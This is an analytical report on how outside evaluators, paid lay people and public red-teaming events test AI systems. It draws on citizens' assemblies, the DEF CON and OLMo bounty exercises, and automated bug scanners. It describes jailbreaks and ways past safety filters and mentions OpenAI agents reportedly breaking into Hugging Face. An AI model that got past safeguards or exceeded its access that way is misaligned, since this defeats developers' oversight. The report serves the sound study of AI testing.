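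The opposing argument is that evaluators who stay outside the company miss too much. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. An outsider who tests the public version learns nothing about gaps in those procedures.

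Apollo made this argument while preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But there is independent support for the claim about access. One METR staff member spent three weeks red teaming some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents and discovered several novel vulnerabilities. They could not have tested these systems through a public chatbot, however much time they had.

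The evidence that closeness does harm is weaker. METR's staff criticised Anthropic's February report and corrected its public account of its progress despite their social ties. This counts against the claim that METR can't act as a check at all, but its judgements could still be biased, because a slightly too generous reading of ambiguous evidence would be hard to detect. Suppressed findings are also harder to observe than missed opportunities for access.

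On the present evidence, denying evaluators access to keep them impartial would be a mistake. Other measures can strengthen their independence, such as adding a second team with no social ties to the company or letting someone other than the developer appoint and remove evaluators. But access alone may achieve little. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the work may have little effect if companies give the findings little consideration in their decisions.

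### Evidence that would decide between them

Apollo proposes that embedded evaluators test a developer's specific safety claims. At OpenAI, for example, it will examine the claims that training did not give models an incentive to subvert control and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. Testing specific claims would also make it possible to measure the effects of closeness to the developer and access separately.

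Organisers could divide a company's private risk report into 40 claims and have several teams judge whether the evidence supports each one. Some teams would have worked inside the company for months and others would have no ties to it, but both groups would see the same documents. If the teams with ties were consistently more generous, those ties would be the likely cause. A third group, also without ties, would see only the public version of the report, and comparing its judgements with those of the outsiders who saw the private documents would show what access adds. The organisers could plant a few errors in the documents so that they knew some of the right answers.

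This would not capture what people learn from working beside employees, so it could underestimate the benefit of working inside the company. It would also need a company willing to show confidential documents to outsiders. An easier approach is to wait until a serious problem becomes public and then find out what the embedded evaluators knew beforehand.

| What the evaluators knew beforehand | Likely weakness |
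|---|---|
| They never had access to the evidence | Too little access |
| They had the evidence but missed its importance | Too little time or skill, or too much trust in the company |
| They recognised the problem, but the developer kept it out of their report | Too little freedom to publish |
| They recognised the problem and chose not to report it | Too little independence |

An investigator would need the evaluators' notes and their correspondence with the company, and both sides would have to agree to keep these records. In the meantime, companies and evaluators could publish how many interviews the company refused, how many redactions it requested, and how often it declined to confirm what an employee had said. A low number of refusals would not prove that evaluators were independent, since they might have stopped asking. But a rise in refusals just as the findings became more serious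 would be a clear warning.

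## What citizens' assemblies show about preparing lay people

Unlike the evaluators at METR and SecureBio, most members of the public do not know how to test a model. The case for preparing and paying them depends on whether teaching, time and practical help can make up much of the difference. Citizens' assemblies are a good source of evidence because their organisers have spent decades teaching randomly chosen residents about difficult subjects, and researchers have sometimes measured what those residents learned.

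### From the lottery to the recommendations

Organisers first invite a random sample of residents, usually at least 2,000 people in a small town and around 30,000 for a national assembly. Those willing to take part fill in a short form, and a second lottery picks a group that matches the population by age, gender, region and a measure of income or education. Organisers balance the group this way because volunteers aren't typical of the population. In Lisbon, where they skipped this step, members more often had white-collar jobs and more formal education, according to *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?*.

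The members then learn about the issue. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė analysed 289 lottery-based processes for the OECD and had data on this phase for 157. In 79% of these, experts came to speak and answer questions. Organisers sent out reading before the first meeting in 48%, and members could request information or invite speakers in 35%. One handbook suggests an information kit of 50 to 200 pages, which the members should cover between them rather than each read in full.

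Members meet in small groups to discuss what they have heard. A facilitator keeps the most confident people from doing all the talking and helps the group turn its views into proposals. *Inclusive*, a guide from Involve, a UK organisation that runs assemblies, sets a limit of seven members per facilitator. As a rule of thumb, a recommendation passes if about 80% of members can live with it. The public body that commissioned the assembly should then respond with its reasons, but it can reject the advice.

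The processes in the OECD's data, which include one-day events and short citizens' juries, lasted an average of 3.7 full meeting days over 6.6 weeks. Full citizens' assemblies averaged 18.8 days over 47 weeks. At eight hours a day, the overall average is about 30 hours, which is within the 10 to 40 hours that OpenAI's outside experts spent on GPT-4, and the average for full assemblies is about 150 hours. Almost all the organisers for whom data were available spent at least five weeks preparing before the first meeting.

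### What each kind of support is for

An honorarium replaces some of the income members lose and shows that the organisers value their time. Involve pays £150 a weekend. Some assemblies also run a crèche or pay for care, because money is less useful to a parent who can't find a babysitter. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate reimbursed childcare at up to €18 an hour. It also paid for meals, travel and up to €110 a night for a room, so that people could attend from anywhere in the country. When Scotland's first national assembly moved online during the pandemic, some members needed help with the technology. The Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland*, a research report by civil servants and academics, found that the organisers' support helped with technical problems and members' confidence.

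Organisers have set payment in two ways. According to newDemocracy Foundation's *Financial Compensation* (2020), the first American citizens' juries paid everyone the same daily sum, which has grown to about $150, while Germany's "planning cells" replaced each person's lost earnings. A flat $150 covers only half the loss of someone who gives up $300 in wages. Replacing earnings covers the full loss, but gives nothing to a full-time carer with no wage. The French convention combined the two by paying everyone a daily allowance and paying more to members who could prove they had lost income.

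Of the 172 processes for which Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė had data, 43% offered members no compensation, 44% paid them, and 13% covered only travel or other expenses.

Support can't remove every barrier to taking part. Equality by Lot's *Jacquet* (2023) describes the political scientist Vincent Jacquet's interviews with 34 people who had turned down a place in one of three Belgian assemblies. Their main reasons were personal, such as a clash of dates or wanting to spend the time on their private lives, but many also doubted that the assembly would change anything.

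### Whether higher pay changes who comes

The best comparison of payments is from Austria. In 2024 Marlene Engelhorn, who campaigns for wealth taxes, set up the Good Council, an assembly of 50 residents who met for six weekends to discuss inequality and give away €25 million of her inheritance. Each member received €1,200 a weekend, compared with the €100 a weekend that Austria's government-run climate assembly had paid. Payments to the Good Council's members totalled €360,000.

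*Participation in the Good Council* (Haselmayer, 2025) reports that 14.2% of the 10,000 people invited to the Good Council signed up, compared with a usual rate of about 5%. The pay of €1,200 was unusual, but recipients also had a chance to give away a fortune, news media around the world covered the story, and the organisers provided childcare and interpreters. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the extra response came from the pay.

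Even at that price, the volunteers were far from typical. The share of volunteers with a university degree was 2.3 times the share in the population, while for people with only compulsory schooling it was 0.4 times. But 126 people with only compulsory schooling volunteered for the 12 places set aside for them, so the organisers could still build a balanced assembly. They could probably have done so even if only 5% had signed up, since the same proportions would have given them about 44 volunteers from that group.

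Pay seemed to matter most to people whom assemblies often miss. In model estimates from Haselmayer's survey of 302 members and other volunteers, 8% of unemployed people would say the payment didn't matter at all, compared with 22% of people in work and 34% of pensioners. Pay also mattered more to people with little interest in politics. The survey covered only people who had already volunteered, so it can't show who would have stayed away even if offered €100.

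Offering people training may be a poor substitute for paying them. In a randomised survey experiment described in *How Not to Increase Participation in Local Government*, offering skills training made people less willing to join local committees, and offering social recognition made no difference. An organiser who needs volunteers for AI testing might therefore do better to advertise the payment than the training.

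None of this shows that paid members reason better. Everyone in the Good Council received the same rate, and an honorarium doesn't depend on how carefully a member thinks. A higher honorarium could still improve the discussion by attracting people with different experience, much as higher bounties may attract different searchers. To separate the effect of pay on reasoning from its effect on who joins, organisers would have to randomise the payments they offer, as in a trial of bounty rewards. *Representative Personalities?* (Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, 2024) reports a large field experiment on an Austrian assembly, but the experiment varied the wording of the invitation, not the pay.

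### Whether a promise to act keeps people involved

Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė report that when public decision-makers commit to an assembly, more people accept the invitation and fewer drop out. Academic experiments and assemblies run by civil society groups have had more trouble recruiting and keeping a representative group.

This is a correlation, and it rests on earlier research by Chwalisz. The OECD's own data can't be used to test it, because public authorities commissioned every case. A government may also choose more pressing topics than a university would, have more money to spend, and send its invitations in the name of a mayor or minister. Any of these could raise the response rate.

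The Good Council had no political backing, yet it drew a high response and lost only two of its original 50 members, one before the first meeting and one after the first weekend. It did guarantee that members' decisions about the money would take effect. Perhaps people want their work to have consequences, whoever guarantees them. If so, AI developers could easily offer something similar by promising to answer every finding and say what they will do about it.

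### How much members learn

Researchers gave members of the Citizens' Assembly of Scotland multiple-choice questions about the country's budget and taxes before and after a weekend on those subjects. The share of members who answered correctly rose on all four questions, but was above half on only one afterwards. When the researchers asked again almost a year later, after the pandemic had interrupted the meetings, the share had fallen on three of the four. Members still knew more than the general public, although they had known no more at the start. All but one of those surveyed said they had learned something, so asking people whether they have learned is a poor way to measure how much they have learned.

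On average, members rated how far they had changed their minds at 5.2 out of 10. The change was clearest on tax, where by the end of the weekend more members favoured an increase and fewer had no opinion.

The assembly had to consider the future of the whole country in a short time, so members sat through several presentations in a day, and facilitators had to cut off good discussions to reach the next item. Organisers knew that games and other active exercises worked well but used few of them, partly for lack of time. Members could not tell which facts they would need later, so they had little reason to remember any in particular.

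The researchers coded a sample of the recorded discussions and found that 97% of contributions did not refer to any expert's opinion. The share that did was 40% in the first weekend and close to zero after that. Members argued mostly from their own experience. Only 6% of their demands came with a reason that clearly supported them, according to the Scottish Government. Facilitators were partly responsible because they seldom asked for reasons. When they began to ask more often, members gave more reasons.

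*The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence on learning because it compares assembly members with volunteers whom the lottery had not picked. The researchers asked both groups how much of Austria's wealth the richest 1% of households own. Just over 40% of members chose the right range, compared with 14.6% of the other volunteers, and members were still better informed eight months later. But this was a single question, and only 38 members answered it. The researchers counted 40 to 49% as correct, but their paper also cites estimates of about 30%, so they were partly testing whether members remembered the figure the experts had taught them.

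In the same experiment, members showed no gain in confidence in their political abilities. This is relevant to AI developers who hope a few weekends of preparation will turn people into confident, long-term testers.

Numbers seem especially hard to teach. *Using a Deliberative Poll on breast cancer screening* describes a Danish poll in which members of the public watched videos about screening and discussed it online. On a 13-question test, participants' grasp of the concepts improved more than their knowledge of the numbers, which rose by 21 to 33%. This was even though the organisers had rounded the numbers, handed out a fact sheet and accepted a fairly wide range of answers as correct.

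Only one of these bodies of research compares shorter and longer preparation. In a Citizens' Initiative Review, 20 to 24 American voters study a ballot measure and write a summary of it for other voters. Researchers surveyed 318 panellists from fifteen reviews held between 2010 and 2018. The first four lasted five days, and the rest three and a half to save money. Panellists in the longer reviews were surer that they had learned enough to decide (4.83 out of 5, compared with 4.57). They also reported changing their opinions more (1.42 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.12). But they did not rate the panel's weighing of the arguments significantly higher.

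It is hard to attribute these differences to the extra time. The longer reviews were all state-authorised and held in Oregon by 2012, while many of the shorter ones were unofficial trials elsewhere. Opinions also tended to change more when reviews were official. And the researchers measured how informed people felt, which the Scottish tests show can be very different from what they know.

### An expert among the members

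In 2019 an academic who had spent ten years writing about deliberative democracy won a place by lottery in a citizens' assembly on air quality. The council of Kingston upon Thames, in London, had convened just over 40 residents for two weekends. The academic thought the organisers ran it very well, but came away doubting that members digest evidence the way researchers assume.

After two days of talks, the academic could recall only one speaker in any detail, a man from an energy company who kept telling members to question the facts but gave no evidence for his own claims. Others at the table found him refreshing. Members dozed off in the afternoons and remembered odd fragments, depending on how tired or hungry they had been.

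On the third day, a well-liked older man said he was relieved that an expert had approved of his wood-burning stove. The expert had said the opposite. Everyone else at the table realised this, but nobody corrected him because it would have humiliated him. A red teamer with the same misunderstanding might mark a chatbot's false reassurance about wood smoke as correct.

This is one person's account of a few tables, and the academic still supports assemblies. But the account also casts doubt on the surveys that make assemblies look successful. As members filled in their evaluation forms, one who was disillusioned told the academic that he didn't want to cause trouble or put anyone out of a job.

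Defenders can point to Climate Assembly UK, which held a session on critical thinking to help members assess competing evidence. *Evaluation of CAUK* concludes that members understood and learned from the information, and that most thought it was sufficient and balanced. That conclusion relies partly on the kind of self-report the academic distrusts. An essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences mentions Fort Collins, Colorado, where two-thirds of voters approved a land-use plan developed by twenty randomly selected residents. The vote shows that the plan was popular, but not that the residents had mastered the evidence.

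A better reply is that a group can know more than any of its members, since each remembers different fragments. But this works only if people correct each other, and nobody corrected the man with the stove. In Scotland, too, most of the facilitators interviewed thought members had not challenged each other enough. The researchers linked this to the organisers' emphasis on common ground.

The measured gains in Austria and Denmark are the best evidence against the academic's doubts, because they don't depend on members' assessments of themselves. They show that lay people learn from good preparation. They also fit the academic's account of uneven learning, since more than half of the Good Council's members still got the question about wealth wrong.

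### Which lessons carry over to red teaming

The practices most likely to be useful in AI testing are those that deal with problems lay people would have in any demanding task.

| Practice | How it could help red teaming | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Honoraria, childcare and travel | More people can afford to take part | Whether the wider group finds deeper flaws |
| Teaching by experts | Testers can recognise errors that they would otherwise miss | Whether learning facts makes people better at finding flaws, which probably also takes practice |
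| Lessons shortly before the task | Testers forget less of what they need | How long they should practise before the real test |
| Facilitators who ask for reasons | Reports explain why an output is harmful | Whether the questions steer testers towards the facilitator's own ideas |
| A promise to respond | Testers have a reason to finish the work | Whether a company's promise is as persuasive as a government's |

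Facilitators can steer participants. In the Scottish discussions, 31% of facilitators' contributions introduced a new idea. In a red-teaming session, that could lead everyone at a table to look for the same flaw.

The search for common ground is poorly suited to red teaming. By the end of the Good Council, 87% of the members surveyed favoured a wealth tax that exempted the first €1 million, an option already on the assembly's website. Such agreement helps a government choose a policy, but red teamers look for problems nobody has noticed, so it helps if they think differently from each other. Suppose 40 testers each have a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%. If they talk first and settle on five ideas, they are in effect making only five independent searches, and the chance falls to 23%.

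Testers could still learn together before they start, since the Scottish members seemed to learn at least as much from each other as from the experts. They would then test alone and meet again to compare results. Discussing the results could help them rate severity, because whether a chatbot's answer about immigration is unfair depends on values as well as facts. Discussion would add little on purely technical questions, such as whether an attack can be reproduced. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė cite guidance that such questions are unsuitable for public deliberation. Nobody seems to have compared this sequence with having testers work together throughout.

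A balanced lottery is also better suited to judging than to searching for harms. If noticing a certain harm takes experience that 1% of the population has, such as living with a rare illness, a random group of 50 has only a 39% chance of including anyone with that experience. An organiser worried about that harm should recruit people with the illness directly.

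## What short public red-teaming exercises have found

In August 2023, visitors to the hacker conference DEF CON had 50 minutes each to find flaws in AI models, whereas members of citizens' assemblies usually have several days to learn about their subject. According to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*, 2,244 people took part. Each tested a randomly assigned language model from one of eight developers. The 21 challenges included getting a model to invent a landmark, fail at maths or make a discriminatory statement.

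The public broadcaster KQED described a game board that offered 20 points for a false claim about a historical political figure and 50 for bias against a particular group. The organisers tried to attract people who would not normally attend. Gillespie and colleagues note that even children with no programming knowledge could take part. The organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* reports that the nonprofit SeedAI flew in 220 students.

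Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* reports that participants and models exchanged 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations. These totals don't show how many flaws participants found. The average participant had about eight conversations of nine messages each, and each conversation took just over six minutes. The slots add up to about 1,870 hours, roughly a working year for one person. Spread evenly over eight models and 21 challenges, that is only 11 hours for each combination.

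### Later exercises

In autumn 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence gave participants more time. In the online round that Kennedy and colleagues describe, 457 participants tried to make a TV guide reveal plot twists, a meal planner ignore a user's diet, and a travel adviser state falsehoods. NIST used these harmless tasks as stand-ins for leaks of private or dangerous information, harmful bias and confident errors (NIST, 2025). It prepared testers with its *ARIA Orientation Slides Red Teamers*, which suggested tactics such as asking about fictional landmarks.

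The highest scorers went on to attack AI office software at CAMLIS, a security conference in Virginia. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, around 40 researchers found 139 new ways past the safeguards in two days.

At DEF CON in 2024, the organisers switched to a bug bounty on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants filed 200 reports in two days and earned $7,400 from a pool of $10,000, or about $15 per participant. It does not give the number of reports the judges accepted. But one tester received $2,000 in three large awards, so if every award was at least $50, at most about 110 reports earned money.

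| Exercise | People | Time each | Preparation | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | 50 minutes | 21 set challenges | Points | 17,469 conversations |
| NIST online round, 2024 | 457 | Flexible, during September and October | Orientation slides | A place in the final for the top 30 | A broken rule in 18% of calibrated judgements, for all NIST's kinds of testing together |
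| CAMLIS final, 2024 | 30 to 40 | Two days | The online round | None that the organisers mention | 139 new ways past safeguards |
| OLMo bounty, 2024 | 495 | Up to two days | A three-part rubric, then advice from judges | Mostly $50 or $500 a report | 200 reports, at most 110 of them paid |

The 18% figure (49 of 267 judgements) also covers scripted tests and ordinary use, so it isn't the volunteers' success rate. In 111 of the 964 uncalibrated judgements, NIST's annotators could not tell whether the application had broken a rule, even though the rules covered matters as simple as plot spoilers.

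Two other exercises looked for subtler harms. Adversarial Nibbler, an online challenge that began in July 2023, asked the public for innocent-looking prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures. In late 2024, Humane Intelligence and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran a challenge on cultural bias across nine countries and languages. Kennedy and colleagues describe its design but give no count of participants or findings.

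Humane Intelligence also ran a crowdsourced exercise for the US Defense Department on medical uses of AI, in which participants reported 800 vulnerabilities, according to CDO Magazine. Prize contests for skilled attackers are much larger. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts in its agent contest that year, of which about 3% succeeded.

### What people find in an hour

Singh and colleagues report that at a public event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, a participant asked a model about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black neighbourhood in Georgia that disappeared under an artificial lake. The model could not answer. Like the student who asked about a small home town in India, this participant found a gap with a plain question that a developer's staff would probably not have thought to ask. Short sessions are well suited to finding such flaws because participants already have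 the knowledge they need.

Adversarial Nibbler's innocent-looking prompts work in a similar way. Finding them takes little skill at attacking a system, but the person must recognise that the picture is harmful. People often disagree about whether a picture is harmful, so the challenge's creators planned for disagreement when they checked and analysed the data. In Singapore, according to Kennedy and colleagues, the exercise produced useful data for building new tests, and the government is following up the problem areas it identified.

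Adding participants doesn't help find a flaw if each session is too short to set up the attack. If each hour of testing had a 1 in 500 chance of exposing a particular flaw, the 234 or so hours of testing on each model at DEF CON in 2023 would give a 37% chance of finding it. But if the attack took two hours to set up, nobody with a 50-minute slot could complete it.

The time limit also affects what people choose to try. Feffer and colleagues noted in their 2024 survey that red teamers tend to return to easy areas, and this also happened at DEF CON. Singh and colleagues cite a similar observation by Anthropic that the results of community red teaming covered general types of harm more than specific threats in high-risk areas.

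Opening an exercise to anyone does not guarantee wide coverage. Most reports in the OLMo bounty were about getting past the filter against harmful content, presumably because many hackers already knew how to do that. McGregor and colleagues think they could judge every report partly because the hackers had similar experience. A more varied group would have needed judges with more kinds of expertise.

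### One report in the OLMo bounty

*How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, published by the Georgetown University think tank CSET, is the winner's account. This account and the judges' paper together describe the path of a finding from the first idea to the developer's response.

The organisers asked testers to report flaws in relation to OLMo's model card, which describes what the model is meant to do and how well it does it. One bad answer was not enough, because the card's claims were statistical. For example, one claim was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups. If the model refuses exactly 95%, a tester who asks 20 such questions has a 64% chance of getting at least one improper answer. Four or more would be good evidence against the claim, since the chance of that is only 1.6%. This holds only if the tester hasn't selected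 only the questions that produced improper answers, so it helped that the platform logged every prompt.

The winner did not understand this at first and tried to break the safeguards in the usual way. After talking to an organiser, the winner realised that the target was the model card. The card suggested that OLMo could handle all common uses and didn't mention legal advice.

The winner first asked OLMo to agree with common misconceptions about the law. It often did, but checking this meant reading every answer closely. The winner then asked for summaries of laws that did not exist, such as a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation". OLMo confidently supplied a bill number and a description. Recognising that this summary was false required no legal training.

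The winner of the prize for the best single submission first sent in a report with eight prompts that usually worked and statistics for each. The judges replied that the report had great potential but needed 20 different prompts to qualify for a larger bounty, so the winner wrote 12 more, with new invented documents. The Allen Institute added a warning about professional advice to the model card.

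Using invented laws was a clever way to work around a lack of specialist knowledge, but it would not reveal a subtle error about a real law. The winner concluded that testing a model's legal advice requires a panel of lawyers.

The finding was also not entirely new to the developer, despite the prize. McGregor and colleagues disclose that other OLMo documentation already ruled out legal advice, but participants had not seen it. The report exposed a gap between two documents, and the immediate result was a warning rather than a safer model. They argue that the warning makes responsible users much less likely to repeat known accidents, such as lawyers filing court papers that cite invented cases, but it can help only users who read the model card.

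### How judging shaped the findings

The judges assessed each report by hand and worked nonstop all weekend, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*. To save time, they checked each report quickly and fully reviewed only those that passed. They sent most reports back after the quick check, usually because the tester had shown one example of a known weakness rather than a systematic failure.

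On the first day, the judges changed the rules to add $50 awards for interesting single prompts, and kept the $500 awards for systematic failures. Testers could mass-produce prompts that qualified for $50, so by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks.

One security engineer was frustrated first when the judges rejected single prompts and again when they stopped paying for single jailbreaks. After several conversations with the judges, the engineer produced systematic evidence and earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid out. McGregor and colleagues believe the engineer would not have got that far without both the early $50 payments and the later, stricter standard. This is one case, but it suggests that feedback and small rewards can lead a tester from quick finds to deeper ones within two days.

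From the second day, the organisers also narrowed the search by accepting samples only in English, because the judges had trouble grading languages such as Japanese and Korean. This was reasonable for a tired panel, but it ruled out many of the language-specific flaws that an open exercise should be good at finding.

The judges also discovered that the organisers had connected OLMo to its separate safety filter more permissively than intended. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the answer outright. Many of the reported flaws reflected this arrangement, which participants could not see. Better documentation might have let them distinguish weaknesses in the model from problems with how it was set up for the event.

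For future events, McGregor and colleagues recommend showing participants examples of successful reports and letting them label a model's outputs as safe or unsafe. They also recommend a reputation system that screens out people with a record of poor submissions. This would save judges a lot of work, but organisers would still need a way to admit beginners, who have no record.

### Volunteers, organisers and follow-up

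Singh and colleagues interviewed volunteers for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. The volunteers wanted different things from public events. Amari, a community college student at DEF CON in 2023, valued learning from experts and hoped to help close a gap in AI skills that affected the Black community. Zuri, another student there, liked the idea of shifting power over AI but worried that participants might give away personal data without realising it. Zuri suspected that the companies looked good in public while "they're just harvesting data".

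Organisers also had several aims. Luke, an AI safety and governance expert, saw each community college as a source of unusual local problems to test a model on. Samantha, who had helped organise an event, thought the public mainly wanted protection and did not need to be involved in the details of AI design. She expected a few participants to do far better than everyone else, as happened in the OLMo bounty.

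These aims call for different instructions. A list of harms, such as DEF CON's 21 challenges, helps beginners get started and makes gaps in coverage less likely. But Paras, a practitioner, said that people given a list tend to fall back on it, even when the organisers encourage them to look further. Open instructions give people more room to find unexpected flaws, though beginners may not know where to start.

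Follow-up was the weakest part of these exercises. Paras explained that a company won't change a policy because of one example. Staff first have to look for similar cases, work out whether they form a pattern and measure how common it is. Volunteers usually supply the example, and the company then decides whether the slower work is worth doing. Will, a security practitioner, thought red teaming was often a waste of time because developers had no process for acting on the results.

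Even paid testers seldom learn what happened to their findings. David, a participant in one company's exercise, heard that the company might use the prompts to update its filters, but he never found out whether it did. In the OLMo bounty, by contrast, the judges represented the developer and could change the model card during the event.

### Publicity or useful testing

Critics suspect that public exercises mainly make companies look responsible. Feffer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people more than they protect them. They were criticizing red teaming in general, but the criticism clearly could apply to a large event with cameras and famous sponsors. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), the White House praised the first DEF CON challenge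 as a prototype and said that it had helped to create norms for outside testing. An event can have this political benefit without finding any new flaws.

One argument for these events is that they train testers. A student told Singh and colleagues that many of her peers at DEF CON planned to go back to college and start projects on generative AI. In the blog post *Red Teaming 2*, a CAMLIS finalist with a humanities doctorate describes gaining unexpected insight into how plain language can defeat safeguards. These accounts are encouraging, but people who enjoyed an event are more likely to talk about it, and planning a project doesn't show that someone has gained skills. The security engineer's progress is better evidence, because judges saw the reports improve.

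The claim that public events widen coverage has better support. The questions about Oscarville and the town in India drew on knowledge that companies lacked. But the OLMo bounty was open to everyone at a conference and still attracted mostly one kind of attack.

How an exercise's findings are used is a better guide to its value than how many people took part. The 2023 challenge produced an open dataset, which Humane Intelligence used to create a bounty programme the following year. The OLMo bounty led the developer to change its documentation. The CAMLIS exercise seems to have found the most new attacks for its size, but NIST never published the results, reportedly for political reasons, so developers other than the four companies involved could not use them. Organisers who want an event to be more than publicity should therefore agree beforehand who will respond to each report and what will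 be published.

### Testing preparation and payment together

None of these exercises can show whether preparation or payment would have made the findings deeper. The CAMLIS finalists had more time than the DEF CON participants, but they had also qualified by scoring well. The OLMo testers could earn money, but their task was different and judges gave them personal advice.

One trial could test both conditions. Organisers would recruit 400 people and assign them at random to four groups of 100:

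| | No payment | $100 honorarium |
|---|---|---|
| **No preparation** | 100 people | 100 people |
| **Two-hour lesson** | 100 people | 100 people |

The lesson would include accepted and rejected reports and practice on another model. Everyone would then have the same four hours, model and instructions, and the judges would not know who was in which group. The organisers would still count people in the unpaid groups who left early, since a lack of payment could affect the results partly by causing people to drop out.

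This design needs fewer participants than two separate trials because each person counts towards both comparisons. The same 400 people would be split into 200 with a lesson and 200 without, and into 200 paid and 200 unpaid. As in the trial of bounty rewards, groups of that size would probably be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 20% in the share who find a serious flaw. NIST's online round was large enough for such a trial. Testing whether payment works better for people who have had the lesson would require about four times as many participants to detect a difference of the same size. The 2023 DEF CON challenge had more than that.

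The honoraria would cost $20,000, twice the OLMo prize pool. If people filed reports at the same rate as in the OLMo bounty, the judges would receive about 160 reports, fewer than the OLMo panel handled in a weekend. The trial would not show who stays away from unpaid events, because everyone in it would already have signed up.

The judges should record the kind of flaw as well as its severity. A lesson might help people write systematic reports but also lead them all to look in the same places, and a count of accepted reports would not show that.

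## Whether automated testing makes human conditions less important

The judges of the OLMo bounty worked all weekend on 200 reports. On 5 November 2026, the maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, received 45 reports in one automated email. The email came from a scanner that Anthropic runs for important open-source software, and curl had asked to be included.

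If AI agents can search this cheaply, a developer might gain more from buying computing power and hiring people to check the agents' reports than from giving human testers better pay or more hours. That requires the agents to find most of the flaws that people would have found, and to cost less in total, including the cost of checking their reports.

The 45 reports took the maintainers days to check. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, describes the outcome in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). The scanner had labelled all 45 as vulnerabilities, but the maintainers confirmed only five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. The suggested fix in the last report would have created the vulnerability it described. Finding 41 real problems in such heavily tested code is impressive, but the scanner overstated how serious most of them were. Ordinary bugs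 made up 80% of its reports, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year. Part of that gap is due to curl having recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

### Agents and professionals compared

Automation looks cheapest in hacking contests. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) compares an agent with human experts on 54 contest challenges and puts the cost at $109 for the agent and $17,218 for equivalent human labour. But contestants know that each challenge has a solution and can usually tell when they have found it, while testers looking for unknown flaws have neither advantage. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) also reports that people who tried AI at an in-person contest expected less of it afterwards and were less willing to use it again.

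Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, ran a more realistic test on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. This is the study that paid security professionals a flat fee of $2,000 each. The researchers recruited through personal referrals, security communities and professional organisations, and selected ten people using a questionnaire about their experience. Each had access for four days and was asked to work at least ten hours.

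The researchers also built an agent system called ARTEMIS and counted what it found in its first ten hours. They ranked agents and professionals together on a score that combined the severity of the flaws with their technical difficulty. One version of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and nine of its 11 reports were valid. A cheaper version beat five professionals, but only six of its 11 reports were valid. The professionals submitted 71 reports, and 69 were valid.

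The better version of the agent cost $59 an hour to run, almost the same as the roughly $60 an hour that an average American penetration tester earns. The cheaper version cost $18 an hour. Neither cost includes pay for the researcher who watched each session, ready to stop the agent if it did something dangerous.

ARTEMIS and the professionals also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of certain Windows machines through a graphical interface. ARTEMIS had trouble with such interfaces and reported minor flaws in the same tool instead. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not open it.

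Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found but it had missed. It found each of them at least once, which suggests that its main weakness was noticing where to look. A person who knows the system being tested could supply such hints.

The professionals who spent more time actively working did not do better. This is only weak evidence that longer hours don't help, since there were ten people and the researchers measured activity by typing, which leaves out time spent reading or waiting for a scan. A normal engagement lasts one to two weeks, so the study can't show what the professionals would have found with the usual amount of time. The IT staff knew about the test and allowed some actions they would normally have blocked. ARTEMIS ran on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so today's agents would probably do better.

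### How AI-written reports changed bug bounties

When anyone can use such tools, bug bounties can fill with false reports. During 2025, curl received many reports that looked like careful research but described flaws that did not exist. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from over 15% to under 5%, according to a Russian news item, *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Bans failed because people could open new accounts. On 1 February 2026, curl ended its bounty.

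The curl project resumed taking reports through HackerOne in March 2026, without rewards, and the reports were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg estimated that 15 to 16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, although almost every report now involved AI. But reports were arriving at roughly twice the 2025 rate.

Ending the rewards may have discouraged people who submitted junk reports in the hope of payment. The AI tools also improved over the same months, and curl's figures don't separate the two effects. The figures do show that a programme can receive plenty of valid reports without paying for them once searching becomes easy enough.

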